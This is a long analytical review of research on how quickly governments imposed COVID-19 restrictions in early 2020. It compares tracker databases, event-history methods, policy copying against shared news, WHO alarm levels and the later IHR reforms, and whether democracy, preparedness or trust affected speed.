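A comparison limited to Europe is less worrying. *Comparison of the Oxford COVID‐19 Government Response Tracker* (Heemskerk, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2024) checks OxCGRT against a database built by the European Union's disease control agency and its Joint Research Centre, using five measures in Portugal, the Czech Republic, Denmark and the Netherlands. The records were often similar, but the start and end dates differed, and neither database was consistently stricter. For Danish limits on gatherings, both show approximately the same start in March 2020 and the same end in August 2021, but the European database includes several weeks in between without any limits.

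Both sources compiled their records of the first weeks afterwards. The Oxford volunteers began in March, and according to *Assessing the Impact of Non‐Pharmaceutical Interventions During the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, the European team also collected its entries for January to March 2020 retrospectively. Heemskerk and colleagues advise researchers to run their analyses on each database separately.

Agreement also varies with the kind of measure. When CoronaNet had several people code the same sources independently, they agreed on the type of policy about 82 per cent of the time. Agreement was 96 per cent for declarations of emergency and 86 for lockdowns, but 53 for testing and 23 for health monitoring, though the last two figures each rest on fewer than 20 policies. These figures measure agreement on categories, and agreement on dates could be better or worse. They do suggest that adding testing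 and tracing to the end events would not easily solve the East Asia puzzle, because coders find those policies the hardest to classify.

None of these comparisons gives a typical error in days. An error of a few days would hardly affect a 33-day gap between two regions, but it could change the ranking of European governments that closed their schools in the same week.

### Governments with no lag to average

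Sweden and the United States never passed 80 on the Stringency Index, so they have no lag, and other countries had probably not passed it either when Ma and colleagues' data ended on 1 May 2020. The six governments that started before 13 January had an average highest score of 74.6, so at least one of them must have peaked below 80. The paper still gives the group an average of 84.6 days to pass 80, which must either omit a government or include one with an arbitrary date.

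An early cut-off has a similar effect on countries that the virus reached late. By 1 May, a government that took its first measure after 11 March could have a lag of at most about 50 days, while one that started in early January could have nearly 120. A government that was still waiting on 1 May drops out of the average, which makes the remaining governments look quick.

The cut-off also affects Summan and Nandi's finding that the odds of a lockdown within 30 days rose by about 7 per cent for each day later the first case came. Their data ended on 29 April, and they included a country only if it had locked down within 30 days of its first case or had gone at least 30 days without a lockdown. If two countries had their first case on 10 April and only one locked down five days later, that country is in the sample as a quick responder, while the other is missing because its 30 days were not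 over. Every country in the sample with a first case after 30 March is therefore a quick responder, which pushes the estimate up. The true effect of late arrival may well be positive, but is probably smaller than 7 per cent a day.

Event-history analysis keeps such countries in the calculation for as long as there are data on them. In a hypothetical group of ten governments, six close their schools 5, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 40 days after their first case. Two had their first case so late that their data stop on day 15, before they have acted. The other two still have their schools open on day 60, when their data end.

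| Day | Still in the data and yet to act | Act that day | Share acting | Estimated share yet to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 22% | 70% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 56% |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 42% |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 28% |

Each figure in the last column is the one above it multiplied by the share of waiting governments that did not act. On day 20, for example, 70 per cent times 80 per cent is 56 per cent. The two governments with short records count among those waiting on days 5 and 10 and then leave the calculation, without being treated as if they had acted or never would.

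The estimated share yet to act falls below half on day 30, so the median wait is 30 days. Counting only the six governments that acted gives a median of 15 days and a mean of 19. Treating each of the other four as if it had acted on its last day of data raises the mean to 26.5, but that figure would change if the data ran for another month. The true mean cannot be calculated because nobody knows when, if ever, those four would have acted.

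The hazard is the share of countries that act on a given day, among those that have not yet acted. Researchers usually compare groups by estimating a hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 for rich countries against poor ones would mean that, on any given day, a rich country that has not acted is twice as likely to act as a poor one that has not.

The method assumes that governments whose records stop early are as likely to act as those whose records continue. COVID-19 data can easily violate this assumption. Countries with late first cases have short records, and their governments tended to act quickly because the whole world was closing down by then. Once those records end, the method would treat the remaining governments as typical when they are slower than average.

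Measuring each lag from a date that all countries share, such as the WHO's declaration of 30 January, removes much of this difficulty because every country then has a record of the same length. Most governments that acted before their first case also have a positive lag, so a model need not drop them or count them as zero. The researcher can then add each country's confirmed cases as a variable that changes daily. Those counts still depend on testing, so a government that detected few of its infections will appear to have acted with little reason.

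## Why did most governments act in the same two weeks of March 2020?

At the beginning of March 2020, only a handful of governments had strong restrictions. A month later such restrictions were common worldwide, and most of the change came within about two weeks. Hale and colleagues (2021) compared 183 countries and found that most governments moved to a high level of response around the middle of March.

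Few governments were reacting to a large outbreak at home. Most tightened restrictions suddenly before their country's tenth death, and many did so before its tenth recorded case. Hale and colleagues point out that this fits badly with the WHO's guidance, which assumes that each government responds to its own epidemic and doesn't account for governments following one another.

Most governments acted in the same two weeks, so the wide spread in their lags comes mainly from the different dates of their first cases, as with the French and Turkish school closures.

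Most countries also confirmed their first cases close together. In the data that Siedschlag and Yan used, a small group of the 124 countries confirmed a first case around the end of January, and most of the others did so between 1 and 21 March. Most countries therefore confirmed their first case and imposed restrictions within the same three weeks. Many governments acted before their tenth case because they had had little time to find ten. The long lags come mainly from the small group that had cases earlier.

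So the timing of governments' responses was more closely tied to the date than to the course of their own epidemics. The two main possible explanations are that governments copied one another or that they all reacted to the same news.

### Copying other governments

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when governments adopt a measure because other governments have adopted it. In a crisis, a minister who doesn't know whether closing schools works can treat ten other countries' closures as a sign that it does, even if those countries were guessing too. Copying is also politically safer, because voters rarely punish a government for doing what its neighbours did, while the last government to act stands out.

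*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines whether policies spread from one country to another among 36 members of the OECD between 15 January and 30 March 2020. The study chose this group because its members have similar economies, health systems and political institutions. It used OxCGRT to find the first day on which each country had a nationwide school closure, workplace closure, ban on public events, limit on internal movement or public information campaign. It left out public transport closures, which only nine members imposed nationwide. About 80 per cent of the members adopted the same four of these five measures within two weeks. A longer version is Sebhatu, Wennberg and Arora-Jonsson (2020), *Explaining the Homogeneous Diffusion of Covid-19 Policies among Heterogenous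 Countries*.

To measure the influence of other countries, the researchers counted, for each day, how many members in the same region had already adopted each measure. They called this count "adoption density". The regions were Western, Eastern, Southern and Northern Europe, Asia and the Pacific, and the Americas.

They then used a Cox model, a common form of event-history analysis, counting days from each country's first confirmed case. If a government closes its schools on day 20, the model compares it with all the governments that had reached day 20 without closing theirs, and estimates whether it had more adopters around it than they did. The model covers 138 adoptions and controls for national income, tax revenue, inequality, hospital beds, deaths from COVID-19, level of democracy, and the age, density and urban share of the population.

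Each additional adopter in the region raised the chance that a waiting government would act on a given day by about a third (hazard ratio for adoption density 1.32, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54). The effect multiplies, so a government with three adopters in its region was 2.3 times as likely to act as one with none, and a government with five was four times as likely.

A country's own deaths did not help predict adoption. If anything, countries with more deaths per head acted later, though that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The main results did not change when confirmed cases replaced deaths, or when recommendations were counted as well as compulsory rules, although the effect was smaller for recommendations alone.

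Sebhatu and colleagues also ran a separate model for each measure. Adoption density predicted faster adoption in every model, while the level of democracy mattered mainly for schools and workplaces, which more democratic members closed later. They concluded that governments had largely followed each other, and that some had probably locked down sooner than their own situation required and others later.

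The finding about deaths is weaker evidence that governments copied each other than it seems. As the researchers acknowledge, a government that closes its schools early to prevent deaths will have none to report at the time. Ministers in Vienna or Paris in early March were presumably worried by the number of deaths in northern Italy, but the model includes only each country's own deaths.

The regions are also only a rough stand-in for neighbours. The researchers used the United Nations classification, which puts Italy in Southern Europe but Austria, France and Switzerland in Western Europe, so Italy's measures add nothing to the adoption density of three countries it borders. Turkey and Israel are grouped with Japan and New Zealand. Grouping errors like these usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so they are no reason to dismiss the estimate, but they make it harder to tell whose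 example governments were following.

### The same news for everyone

Governments may also have acted at the same time because they learned the same things in the same few days. Italy closed its schools on 4 March and announced a national lockdown on 9 March. The WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. On 16 March, researchers at Imperial College London published a simulation that forecast roughly half a million deaths in Great Britain and over two million in the United States if nobody did anything about the virus. Sebhatu and colleagues describe it as one of the studies political decision-makers cited most.

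The forecast came too late to explain much of the cluster. Poland locked down on 13 March, and French and Turkish schools closed on the day the forecast came out. It could have influenced the United Kingdom, which closed its schools four days later, and other governments that were still undecided.

The Imperial forecast also doesn't match the measures governments chose very well. The Imperial team expected bans on public events to have relatively little effect on deaths, yet these bans were among the most common measures in the OECD. Sebhatu and colleagues see this as a sign that governments were not choosing measures based on evidence of what worked. A simpler reading is that cancelling a concert is much less disruptive than closing a school, and many governments had already banned events before the forecast appeared.

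The evidence that the WHO's announcement prompted governments to act is stronger. Siedschlag and Yan estimated the chance that a government with no domestic restrictions yet would impose some on a given day. This chance was about 16 percentage points higher after 11 March, and the average across the data was 6 per cent. The hazard rose roughly eightfold. A doubling of a country's confirmed cases added only about 1 percentage point to the daily chance.

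Another result from their model hints that the date mattered more than the local outbreak. With cases and the date held constant, the chance of starting restrictions fell by about 3 per cent for each further day since the first case. If governments had acted a set time after their first case, the chance should have risen. Part of the fall is probably a selection effect, because the governments still waiting after a month were the slow ones.

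However, the variable for the WHO's pandemic announcement is 0 up to 11 March and 1 afterwards, so the model can't separate the announcement's effect from the effects of other events that week, such as Italy's lockdown two days earlier and the closures that other governments were announcing. Siedschlag and Yan could not test the announcement's effect in their model of peak restrictions, because every country reached its peak after 11 March.

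It is hard to tell whether governments that acted after Italy's lockdown were responding to what they had learned about the disease or copying a policy. Seeing Italian hospitals overflow may have convinced a government that its own would be next, and it might then have closed its schools even if Italy had kept its schools open. Seeing Italy lock down may also have convinced it that a lockdown was now acceptable in a democracy. Many governments probably drew both conclusions at about the same time.

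### Why the dates alone can't settle it

A pure reaction to shared news can look exactly like copying. Suppose four neighbouring governments all decide to close their schools when they hear the WHO's announcement on 11 March, and none of them pays any attention to the others. Their education ministries need one, two, three and four days to prepare, so the schools close on 12, 13, 14 and 15 March. A researcher who starts counting on 1 March would get this table:

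| Neighbours that have already closed schools | Days that governments spent waiting, added together | Closures | Share closing per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Every closure appears to make the next one far more likely, although nobody copied anybody.

The Cox model of Sebhatu and colleagues reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It compares countries the same number of days after their first case, but that day falls on different dates. For a country with its first case on 1 February, day 20 is 21 February, when hardly any government in Europe had closed anything. For a country with its first case on 25 February, day 20 is 16 March. The second country is much more likely to act on its day 20 and also has more adopters around it, whether or not those adopters influenced it.

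The researchers acknowledge that a link between earlier and later adoptions could mean either that governments copied each other or that they faced a similar problem and acted at about the same time. They therefore counted adopters within a region, reasoning that governments copy nearby countries more than distant ones. They also tried adding an indicator for the days after 11 March. The main results held, but the indicator correlated so strongly with adoption density that they left it out of the published model. The indicator also couldn't capture pressure that grew daily through the following week, because it changes only once.

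The effect was similar but weaker when adopters were counted across the whole OECD instead of the region. Regional copying would produce this result, but so would the larger number of countries, unless the analysis adjusted for it, because the hazard ratio is per additional adopter. Going from no adopters to eight in a region multiplies the hazard by about nine. The same ninefold rise spread over 35 other countries would give a hazard ratio of only about 1.07 per country.

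The recorded dates can also mislead about which government decided first, because they show when a measure took effect. If one government decides on 12 March to close schools from the 16th, and its neighbour decides on 13 March to close them from the 14th, the neighbour appears to have acted first, although it decided a day later.

Comparing governments on the same date would give better evidence of whether they copied each other. If, on 14 March, governments with four neighbours that had already acted were more likely to act than governments with none, and their outbreaks were similar, shared news could not explain the difference, because all of them had heard it. Researchers could also test whether governments followed their trade partners, or countries that share their language or political bloc. If governments followed their main trade partners regardless of distance, that would suggest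 copying, but the study would have to account for flights and other travel between the countries, because the virus also spreads along trade routes.

Dates of decisions would help more than dates of enforcement. *Precaution and Proportionality in Pandemic Politics*, a study of school closures in 173 countries between 28 January and 7 April 2020, goes some way towards this by dating most closures to the first working day after the announcement.

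Minutes of cabinet meetings and scientific committees would be the most direct evidence, because they can record which countries ministers discussed and on which day. But they may understate how much governments copied each other, because ministers are more likely to say on record that the epidemic requires a measure than that other countries are taking it.

Researchers can already test whether governments copied each other by looking at how they lifted restrictions. Sebhatu and colleagues expected governments to copy each other when they relaxed their measures, just as they had when they introduced them. Hale and colleagues found that later decisions didn't cluster as those in March had, and by summer 2020 governments' policies had diverged. This doesn't rule out copying, because governments could still have copied others in their region without producing a worldwide cluster. But it does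 suggest that March had something the later months lacked, and a burst of alarming news that reached every government at once is a good candidate.

The worldwide scale of the cluster supports the same conclusion. 183 countries moved together, whereas restrictions should have spread region by region if governments had copied only their neighbours. Moving together requires either a worldwide signal or a habit of copying whichever countries are in the news. Governments could also resist pressure from neighbours, as Sweden did when Denmark and Norway locked down. Most likely, the news determined the fortnight in which governments acted, and the example of other governments affected which day each one chose. Neither model proves this, but it is consistent with both.

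### Why the alarm of 30 January moved so few

If shared news could prompt almost every government to act in March, the WHO's declaration of an emergency on 30 January should have had some effect too. The declaration was the formal alert under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on health threats that cross borders.

Many governments took small steps around that time, mostly travel rules and information campaigns, but hardly any outside China restricted daily life. There are several plausible reasons for this.

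The WHO did not ask governments to impose closures. When it declares an international emergency, its director-general can issue temporary recommendations, which governments are free to ignore. In January 2020 these called for governments to find, isolate and trace cases, and the WHO advised against restrictions on travel and trade. A government could have followed this advice without closing anything.

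The evidence was also thin on 30 January, when there were fewer than a hundred confirmed cases and no deaths outside China. When Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, he could cite more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. These much worse numbers are another reason not to attribute too much of governments' response to the word "pandemic" itself.

The WHO could also only declare an emergency or not, with no levels in between. It had declared five before, and two of them, for polio and for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were still in force in January 2020. Most governments had never needed to change anything at home because of one. Because the WHO used the same declaration for a regional outbreak of Ebola and for a virus about to reach every country, health ministers could learn little from it about which of the two to prepare for.

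### What has changed since

Governments agreed on 1 June 2024 to amend the International Health Regulations and add a higher warning level, the "pandemic emergency", according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. Pragyan Xetu's *Global health amended International Health Regulations IHR* summarises the conditions: a communicable disease that spreads across countries, overwhelms health systems, disrupts societies and economies, and requires a rapid, coordinated international response. The amended text also covers diseases at high risk of doing these things, so the WHO doesn't have to wait until health systems are overwhelmed to declare an emergency.

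The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025). The regulations have 196 parties. The amendments bind those that did not reject them or enter a reservation before 19 July 2025, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). Italy, whose lockdown had been part of the alarm in 2020, also refused the amendments (9colonne, *WHO USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*). Policy Circle, an Indian website, reports eleven rejections.

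The new pandemic emergency level leaves the WHO's powers over domestic measures much as they were, although the American government argued that the amendments endangered its right to set its own health policy. The director-general can declare a pandemic emergency and issue temporary recommendations, but can't order lockdowns or close borders (Particle News, *Revised WHO Health Rules Take Effect With New Pandemic Emergency Tier*).

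The reform therefore addresses one reason so few governments acted on the alarm of January 2020. It gives the WHO a formal way to say what Tedros could only say informally on 11 March, that an emergency is on a different scale from others. The WHO's recommendations remain optional, and the evidence in the first weeks of an outbreak will be as thin as before. Whether a higher alarm would make governments act sooner depends on how much they were responding to the WHO in March 2020, which the data can't show.

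The second reform, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, is not yet in force. The WHO records that its member states adopted it on 20 May 2025. Unlike the amended regulations, it binds only countries that ratify it, and they can't do so yet. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) reports that Tedros has urged member states to finish an annex so that the agreement can open for signature.

The annex covers the sharing of virus samples and genetic data, and of the vaccines, drugs and tests that companies develop from them. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes the dispute, though its headline wrongly calls the agreement signed. Poorer countries want a guarantee that they will receive the products developed from samples they share, and some want to restrict the database to users who sign a contract. Wealthier countries have accepted that 20 per cent of the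 vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to the WHO, but they fear that conditions on the data would slow research when it is most urgent. The United States has left the WHO and takes no part in the talks. It is making deals with individual countries to exchange health aid for data on pathogens. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute believes these deals could undermine the common system.

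Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026 for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Another two weeks of talks in Geneva ended on 13 November without a final text, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a partisan Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as the World Health Assembly of May 2027, and three more rounds of talks are due between January and March.

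Even a finished agreement would affect the timing of restrictions only indirectly. Rebel News itself points out that, under Article 22, nothing in the text allows the WHO to impose lockdowns. Faster sharing of samples and sequences could give governments better evidence in the first weeks of an outbreak, when evidence was scarcest in 2020, but each government would still decide when to act.

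## Were democracies slower to act?

In 2020 many commentators expected democracies to be slower than authoritarian governments to restrict daily life. The Chinese authorities had sealed off Wuhan without having to answer to a free press, an opposition or independent courts. Researchers soon tested this expectation with tracker data, but their findings conflict, largely because they measured delay from different starting dates and compared different sets of countries.

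### Why a democracy might hesitate

Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020), in *Rights and Deaths*, examined how far the virus had spread in a country when its government introduced each of four measures that restrict liberal rights: school closures, bans on public meetings, compulsory lockdowns and workplace closures. Democracies reacted more slowly than autocracies, and the most firmly established democracies were especially slow. The researchers argue that this is because governments find it hard to encroach on entrenched rights. But many democracies adopted the same measures as autocracies once the threat of death became severe enough.

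Cheibub and colleagues also found that democracies varied widely in their responses, but could not explain why. This variation is a problem for the idea that democracies acted more slowly because they protect rights. Denmark and Norway locked down before anyone there had died, while Sweden, which has a similar political system, never locked down.

Democratic institutions could cause delay in several ways. Sebhatu and colleagues point out that elected leaders can lose office over unpopular restrictions, that opposition parties, courts and ombudsmen all have a say, and that public debate takes time. Leaders may also share the public's reluctance. When Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, defended her government's restrictions in March 2020, she said they were hard to justify in an open democracy.

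The same institutions could also help a government act faster. McMann and Tisch (2021) argue in *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths* that leaders who need millions of votes have more reason to protect the whole population than leaders who depend on the army or a few wealthy families. Most democratic constitutions also give the executive emergency powers, so parliaments and courts need not hold up the first response. A free press may bring news of an outbreak to ministers sooner. We can't tell from theory alone whether these institutions speed up or slow down a response overall.

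### Strong and weaker democracies in the OECD

The best-known evidence that democracies were slower to act comes from Sebhatu and colleagues' study of copying among 36 OECD members. They measured democracy on a 0-to-100 index from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which country experts rate institutions such as elections and the press. The average score was 83 and the standard deviation only 9, so the study mainly compares strong democracies with somewhat weaker ones and provides little evidence about autocracies.

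Each additional point on the index lowered the chance that a government that had not yet acted would do so on a given day by about 6 per cent (hazard ratio 0.939, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.881 to 0.999). Because this compounds, a country 9 points above another would be 57 per cent as likely to act on a given day. The ends of the confidence interval give 32 and 99 per cent, so the data are consistent with anything from a large effect to almost none.

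Another model lets the influence of other countries vary with the level of democracy. Its coefficients imply that each additional country in the region that acted raised a government's chance of acting by roughly 22 per cent at a score of 74 on the index and roughly 55 per cent at 92. Strong democracies were reluctant to go first. Before any country in the region had acted, a government at 92 was about a third as likely to act on a given day as one at 83. Once five had acted, it was nearly 60 per cent as likely, and once nine had, it was almost as likely.

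Sebhatu and colleagues had not expected this result. A plausible explanation is that ministers who must defend a school closure in parliament find it much easier after several neighbouring countries have closed their schools. But the pattern would look the same if strong democracies had waited for the alarming news of mid-March, because by then many countries in most regions had adopted such measures.

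### A test on 186 countries

The most extensive test came out in 2023 and covers 186 countries. Its researchers expected democracies to be slower to restrict civil liberties but quicker to provide economic support, because their leaders depend on voters. They took eight restrictions and three kinds of economic support from OxCGRT, and used V-Dem's classification of governments into four types:

- Liberal democracies hold free and fair elections and also protect personal liberty and the rule of law.
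- Electoral democracies hold free and fair elections but fall short on at least one of the other criteria.
- Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair.
- Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections.

The count starts on 30 January 2020, the day of the WHO's declaration, which keeps most early movers in the data. The researchers also separated the levels of each measure. A government with no rules on workplaces can start by recommending closure, closing some workplaces or closing nearly all of them, and the model estimates how quickly each type of government took each step. If autocracies were more decisive, they would have reached the strictest levels sooner.

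Overall, democracies were not slower to act. Most of the hazard ratios, which compare each type of government with liberal democracies, were close to 1 and not statistically significant. There were a few exceptions. Closed autocracies were quicker to order the strictest workplace closures, and electoral democracies and electoral autocracies were quicker to impose the tightest limits on gatherings. But all three types appeared slower to make cancelling public events compulsory. With so many comparisons, a few significant results would turn up by chance.

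Economic support showed almost no difference either. The exception was debt relief limited to one kind of contract, which liberal democracies introduced sooner.

The researchers then varied nearly every choice they had made. They counted time from each country's first case, replaced the four types with a simple split between democracies and autocracies or with a continuous score, and timed either the strictest level of each measure or any level at all. They also tried different sets of control variables, for a total of 3,696 models. None of these changes altered the overall conclusion.

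They criticise earlier work that ran ordinary regressions on the number of days until a government adopted a measure. Such a regression has no natural place for governments that never acted, and it can't account for anything that changes during the wait. To control for cases, a researcher has to pick one day's count, and the count on the day a government acted depends partly on how long it had waited. Event-history analysis can relate a government's decision on 14 March to the cases known by 13 March.

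They also object that many studies rely on a single measure, a single broad index that hides differences between measures, or a single definition of democracy.

Their own models have weaknesses too. They control for the previous day's Stringency Index, which includes the eight restrictions they were timing. If autocracies had moved early on everything, they would already have been stricter the day before, and the model would attribute part of their lead to the index rather than to the type of government. Models without that control led to the same conclusion, so the control can't explain the whole result. Separating the levels also leaves few events in some categories, and an imprecise estimate near 1 doesn't rule out a modest difference.

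### Counting from the first case

These results differ from the OECD study's in large part because of where the virus arrived first. Early cases appeared mostly in countries with many international travellers, a large share of which are rich democracies. Because most governments acted in the same weeks of March, an early first case usually means a long lag, so democracies would look slower even if every government had acted on the same day.

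Summan and Nandi divided countries at the median level of democracy and found that the less democratic half acted an average of 15.5 days after the first case, and the more democratic half 18.5 days. The three-day gap fell to 2.3 days when they counted from the fifth case and 1.4 days from the tenth. In a regression that controlled for income, region, population and other characteristics, the gap was no longer distinguishable from zero.

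Their model of lockdowns within 30 days also holds the date of the first case constant, and in it the relationship reverses. Each point on a scale from −10 (autocracy) to 10 (full democracy) raised the odds of a lockdown by 5.5 per cent, or about 70 per cent for a ten-point difference. They suggest this is because democratic governments can centralise power in an emergency and have to answer to voters for the voters' health. But they found no clear relationship with school closures or strict lockdowns. The sample also over-represents quick responders among countries that the virus reached late, so the 70 per cent may be partly an artefact of the sample.

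The effect of wealth reverses in the same way. Before any adjustment, Summan and Nandi found that low-income countries acted after 8.6 days on average and high-income countries after 22. With the date of the first case and other characteristics held constant, high-income countries had about five times the odds of a lockdown within 30 days. Because democracies are richer on average, a study that controls for neither wealth nor the date of the first case will probably find that democracies were slow, even if their institutions didn't slow them down.

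The OECD study controls for national income but not for the date of the first case. Turkey, whose short lag comes from its late first case, is also one of the least democratic members of the OECD. Sebhatu and colleagues reran their model after replacing the most extreme democracy scores, such as those of Turkey and Hungary, with less extreme ones, and the effect became stronger. The rerun shows that the result doesn't depend on a couple of unusual scores, but it doesn't correct for the short lags of countries that the virus reached late.

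McMann and Tisch had reached a similar conclusion in their research on response times in 2020. They found that all countries responded quickly whatever their political institutions, except seven that had outbreaks in the first months of the virus's spread.

Counting from the first case can also make democracies look faster, because it misses most of the head start that non-democracies had. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of early research by Sorsa and Kivikoski (2023), summarises a study of 125 countries by Chiplunkar and Das, which found that non-democracies were stricter before their first case. Democracies caught up on closures and other containment measures within a week of that case, and overtook non-democracies on health measures such as testing.

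### Which countries, and which measure of speed

Several other worldwide comparisons agree with the 186-country analysis. Sorsa and Kivikoski report that Lins and colleagues studied 168 countries and found that the type of government had no major influence on the time between the first case and strict isolation rules. In a study of 152 countries, Chen and colleagues found that neither democracy nor media freedom significantly predicted how fast the Stringency Index rose.

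Studies of Europe more often find a difference. *The value conflict between freedom and security* (2022) cites work by Toshkov and colleagues that found European countries with higher freedom scores reacted more slowly. It also cites a study by Gutkowski that found no relationship between freedom and the timing of lockdowns.

*Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* (Redlin, 2022), which used daily data for 173 countries, does support the idea that democracies were slower to act. It found that democracy and stronger institutions both delayed restrictions and made them milder. Richer countries responded faster than poorer ones but less strictly. The data run until October 2021, so the results mix first responses with reactions to later waves, when governments already had laws and routines for imposing closures.

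| Study | Countries | What the researchers timed | More democratic governments were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebhatu and colleagues | 36, OECD | Nationwide measures, from first case | Slower |
| Summan and Nandi | 147 | Lockdown within 30 days of first case | More likely to act |
| Chiplunkar and Das | 125 | Containment and health index, around first case | Milder at first, level within a week |
| Lins and colleagues | 168 | Strict isolation rules, from first case | No different |
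| Chen and colleagues | 152 | Rate at which the Stringency Index rose | No different |
| Redlin | 173 | Restrictions up to October 2021 | Slower and milder |
| 186-country analysis | 186 | First use of eight restrictions, from WHO declaration | No different |

The third column includes several definitions of speed. A government that does nothing until 20 March and then closes everything in two days is fast by Chen and colleagues' measure but slow by most of the others. Speed also differs from strictness. Another study in the same review, Dempere's analysis of 156 countries, found that the most democratic countries had the mildest restrictions but the shortest response times.

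Perhaps only the strongest democracies were slow to act, in which case the results depend on which countries a study includes. Cheibub and colleagues found the longest delays in the strongest democracies, which make up most of an OECD sample. Some exceptions in the 186-country analysis also fit this pattern, since electoral democracies imposed stay-at-home orders and the tightest limits on gatherings sooner than liberal ones. Lundgren and colleagues similarly found, as Sorsa and Kivikoski also report, that weak democracies with poor preparedness were more likely to declare a state of emergency than either dictatorships or strong democracies. But strong democracies were also among the countries that the virus reached first, and none of these results fully separates the effect of strong democracy from that of early arrival.

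Different teams have found that, before adjustment, democracies took longer to act after their first case. They have also found no worldwide difference after adjustment, using different measures and definitions of democracy. The evidence that strong democracies followed their neighbours more closely is much thinner. It comes from one model of 36 countries, and the 186-country analysis leaves the spread of policies between countries to future work. A reasonable estimate is that the type of government changed the date of the first restrictions by a few days at most, while the date of the first case changed the measured lag by weeks.

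### Federal systems, elections and trust

In a federation, states or provinces can close schools without the national government, so researchers have to decide whether those closures count. Sebhatu and colleagues counted only nationwide measures, as did Summan and Nandi. The 186-country analysis counts a measure even if it covers a single region, on the reasoning that local restrictions usually reflect local outbreaks and not indecision. American governors closed schools state by state, so the United States is a late adopter or never adopts under the nationwide rule, but acted as early as its first state under the regional rule. Several old democracies, including Canada, Australia, Germany and Switzerland, are also federations, so the nationwide rule can make democracies as a group look slow.

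This doesn't establish whether federal systems were slower. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* (2020) describes leaving emergencies to states and localities as the safest option for democracy, because it avoids concentrating power. Local control may also lead to an earlier first closure, since one worried governor can order it, but delay closures covering the whole country.

An approaching election could push a government to act or to delay. *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments' Policy Responses* (2021) sets out a model in which governments respond more comprehensively the closer they are to an election, because voters punish leaders who mishandle a crisis. But according to *The Approach to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Georgia*, Georgia's government hesitated to bring back unpopular restrictions before the parliamentary election of 31 October 2020, and the prime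 minister said that month that the political process came first. This is one country during a later wave, so it is weak evidence about how elections affected responses in March 2020.

Voters may not punish leaders as the model assumes. Acharya, Gerring and Reeves (2021), in *Being close to an election does not make health more politically relevant*, ran survey experiments in India, the United Kingdom and the United States in April and May 2020, and found that voters were unlikely to punish or reward politicians for their handling of the pandemic. A repeat in the United States three weeks before the presidential election gave similar results. Respondents became more likely to blame the government for letting the virus spread, but their support for the incumbent stayed the same. However, the timing of government responses depended on what ministers believed in March, and they may well have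 expected voters to care.

There is hardly any evidence on how quickly populist leaders acted. None of the policy-response studies listed in Sorsa and Kivikoski's review tests whether populism was related to speed. The work on populists in the review is about how leaders used emergency powers, for example in Hungary and Poland.

Trust has a clearer association with delay. *Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures in the first wave* (2023) compares 50 countries, of which 47 closed primary schools and only half imposed a nationwide lockdown. Countries with more trust closed schools later, as did richer and more democratic countries. Governments of highly educated populations were also less likely to order a lockdown, and the researchers suggest that these governments relied on people to keep their distance voluntarily. Israel was an exception, ranking sixth in education but imposing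 a nationwide lockdown. However, the researchers examined each characteristic separately, and trust, wealth and democracy tend to occur together. The association with trust may therefore also reflect the virus's early arrival in rich countries.

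## Did preparedness, past epidemics or openness to travel change the speed?

Rich democracies also tend to be the countries that experts rate as best prepared for an epidemic. In the raw figures, the best-prepared governments responded more slowly than others, even though preparation ought to make a government quicker.

The usual measure of preparedness is the Global Health Security Index, which two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published in 2019. It combines 140 variables into a score from 0 to 100, covering prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment. Summan and Nandi split countries at the median score and compared the two groups' average delays before national school closures, travel bans and lockdowns. They did the same for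 the share of children in the population, and compared income groups.

| Countries | Days from first case | Days from fifth case | Days from tenth case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness above the median | 22.0 | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| Preparedness below the median | 9.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| High income | 22.0 | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| Low income | 8.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Share of under-15s below the median | 21.9 | 15.6 | 13.0 |
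| Share of under-15s above the median | 11.2 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

The gap between more and less prepared countries is about 12 days when counted from the first case and about nine when counted from the tenth. It shrinks much less than the gap between more and less democratic countries, which falls by more than half.

The mix of measures may explain some of the difference. The averages pool all three measures but include each government only for the ones it took. Lockdowns came about eight days after school closures, so a group of countries that closed schools but rarely locked down would look quicker than it was.

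Summan and Nandi then ran regressions on the length of the delay, controlling for the type of measure, region, income, population, type of government and several other characteristics. Better-prepared countries still had longer delays in all six versions, but the difference was much smaller, and it was significant at the 5 per cent level in only three. In their main estimate, a country that scored 20 points higher on the index would take about 15 and a half days instead of 12, with a confidence interval of about 12 to 19 days. High-income countries also had longer delays in every version, but the difference was significant in only one.

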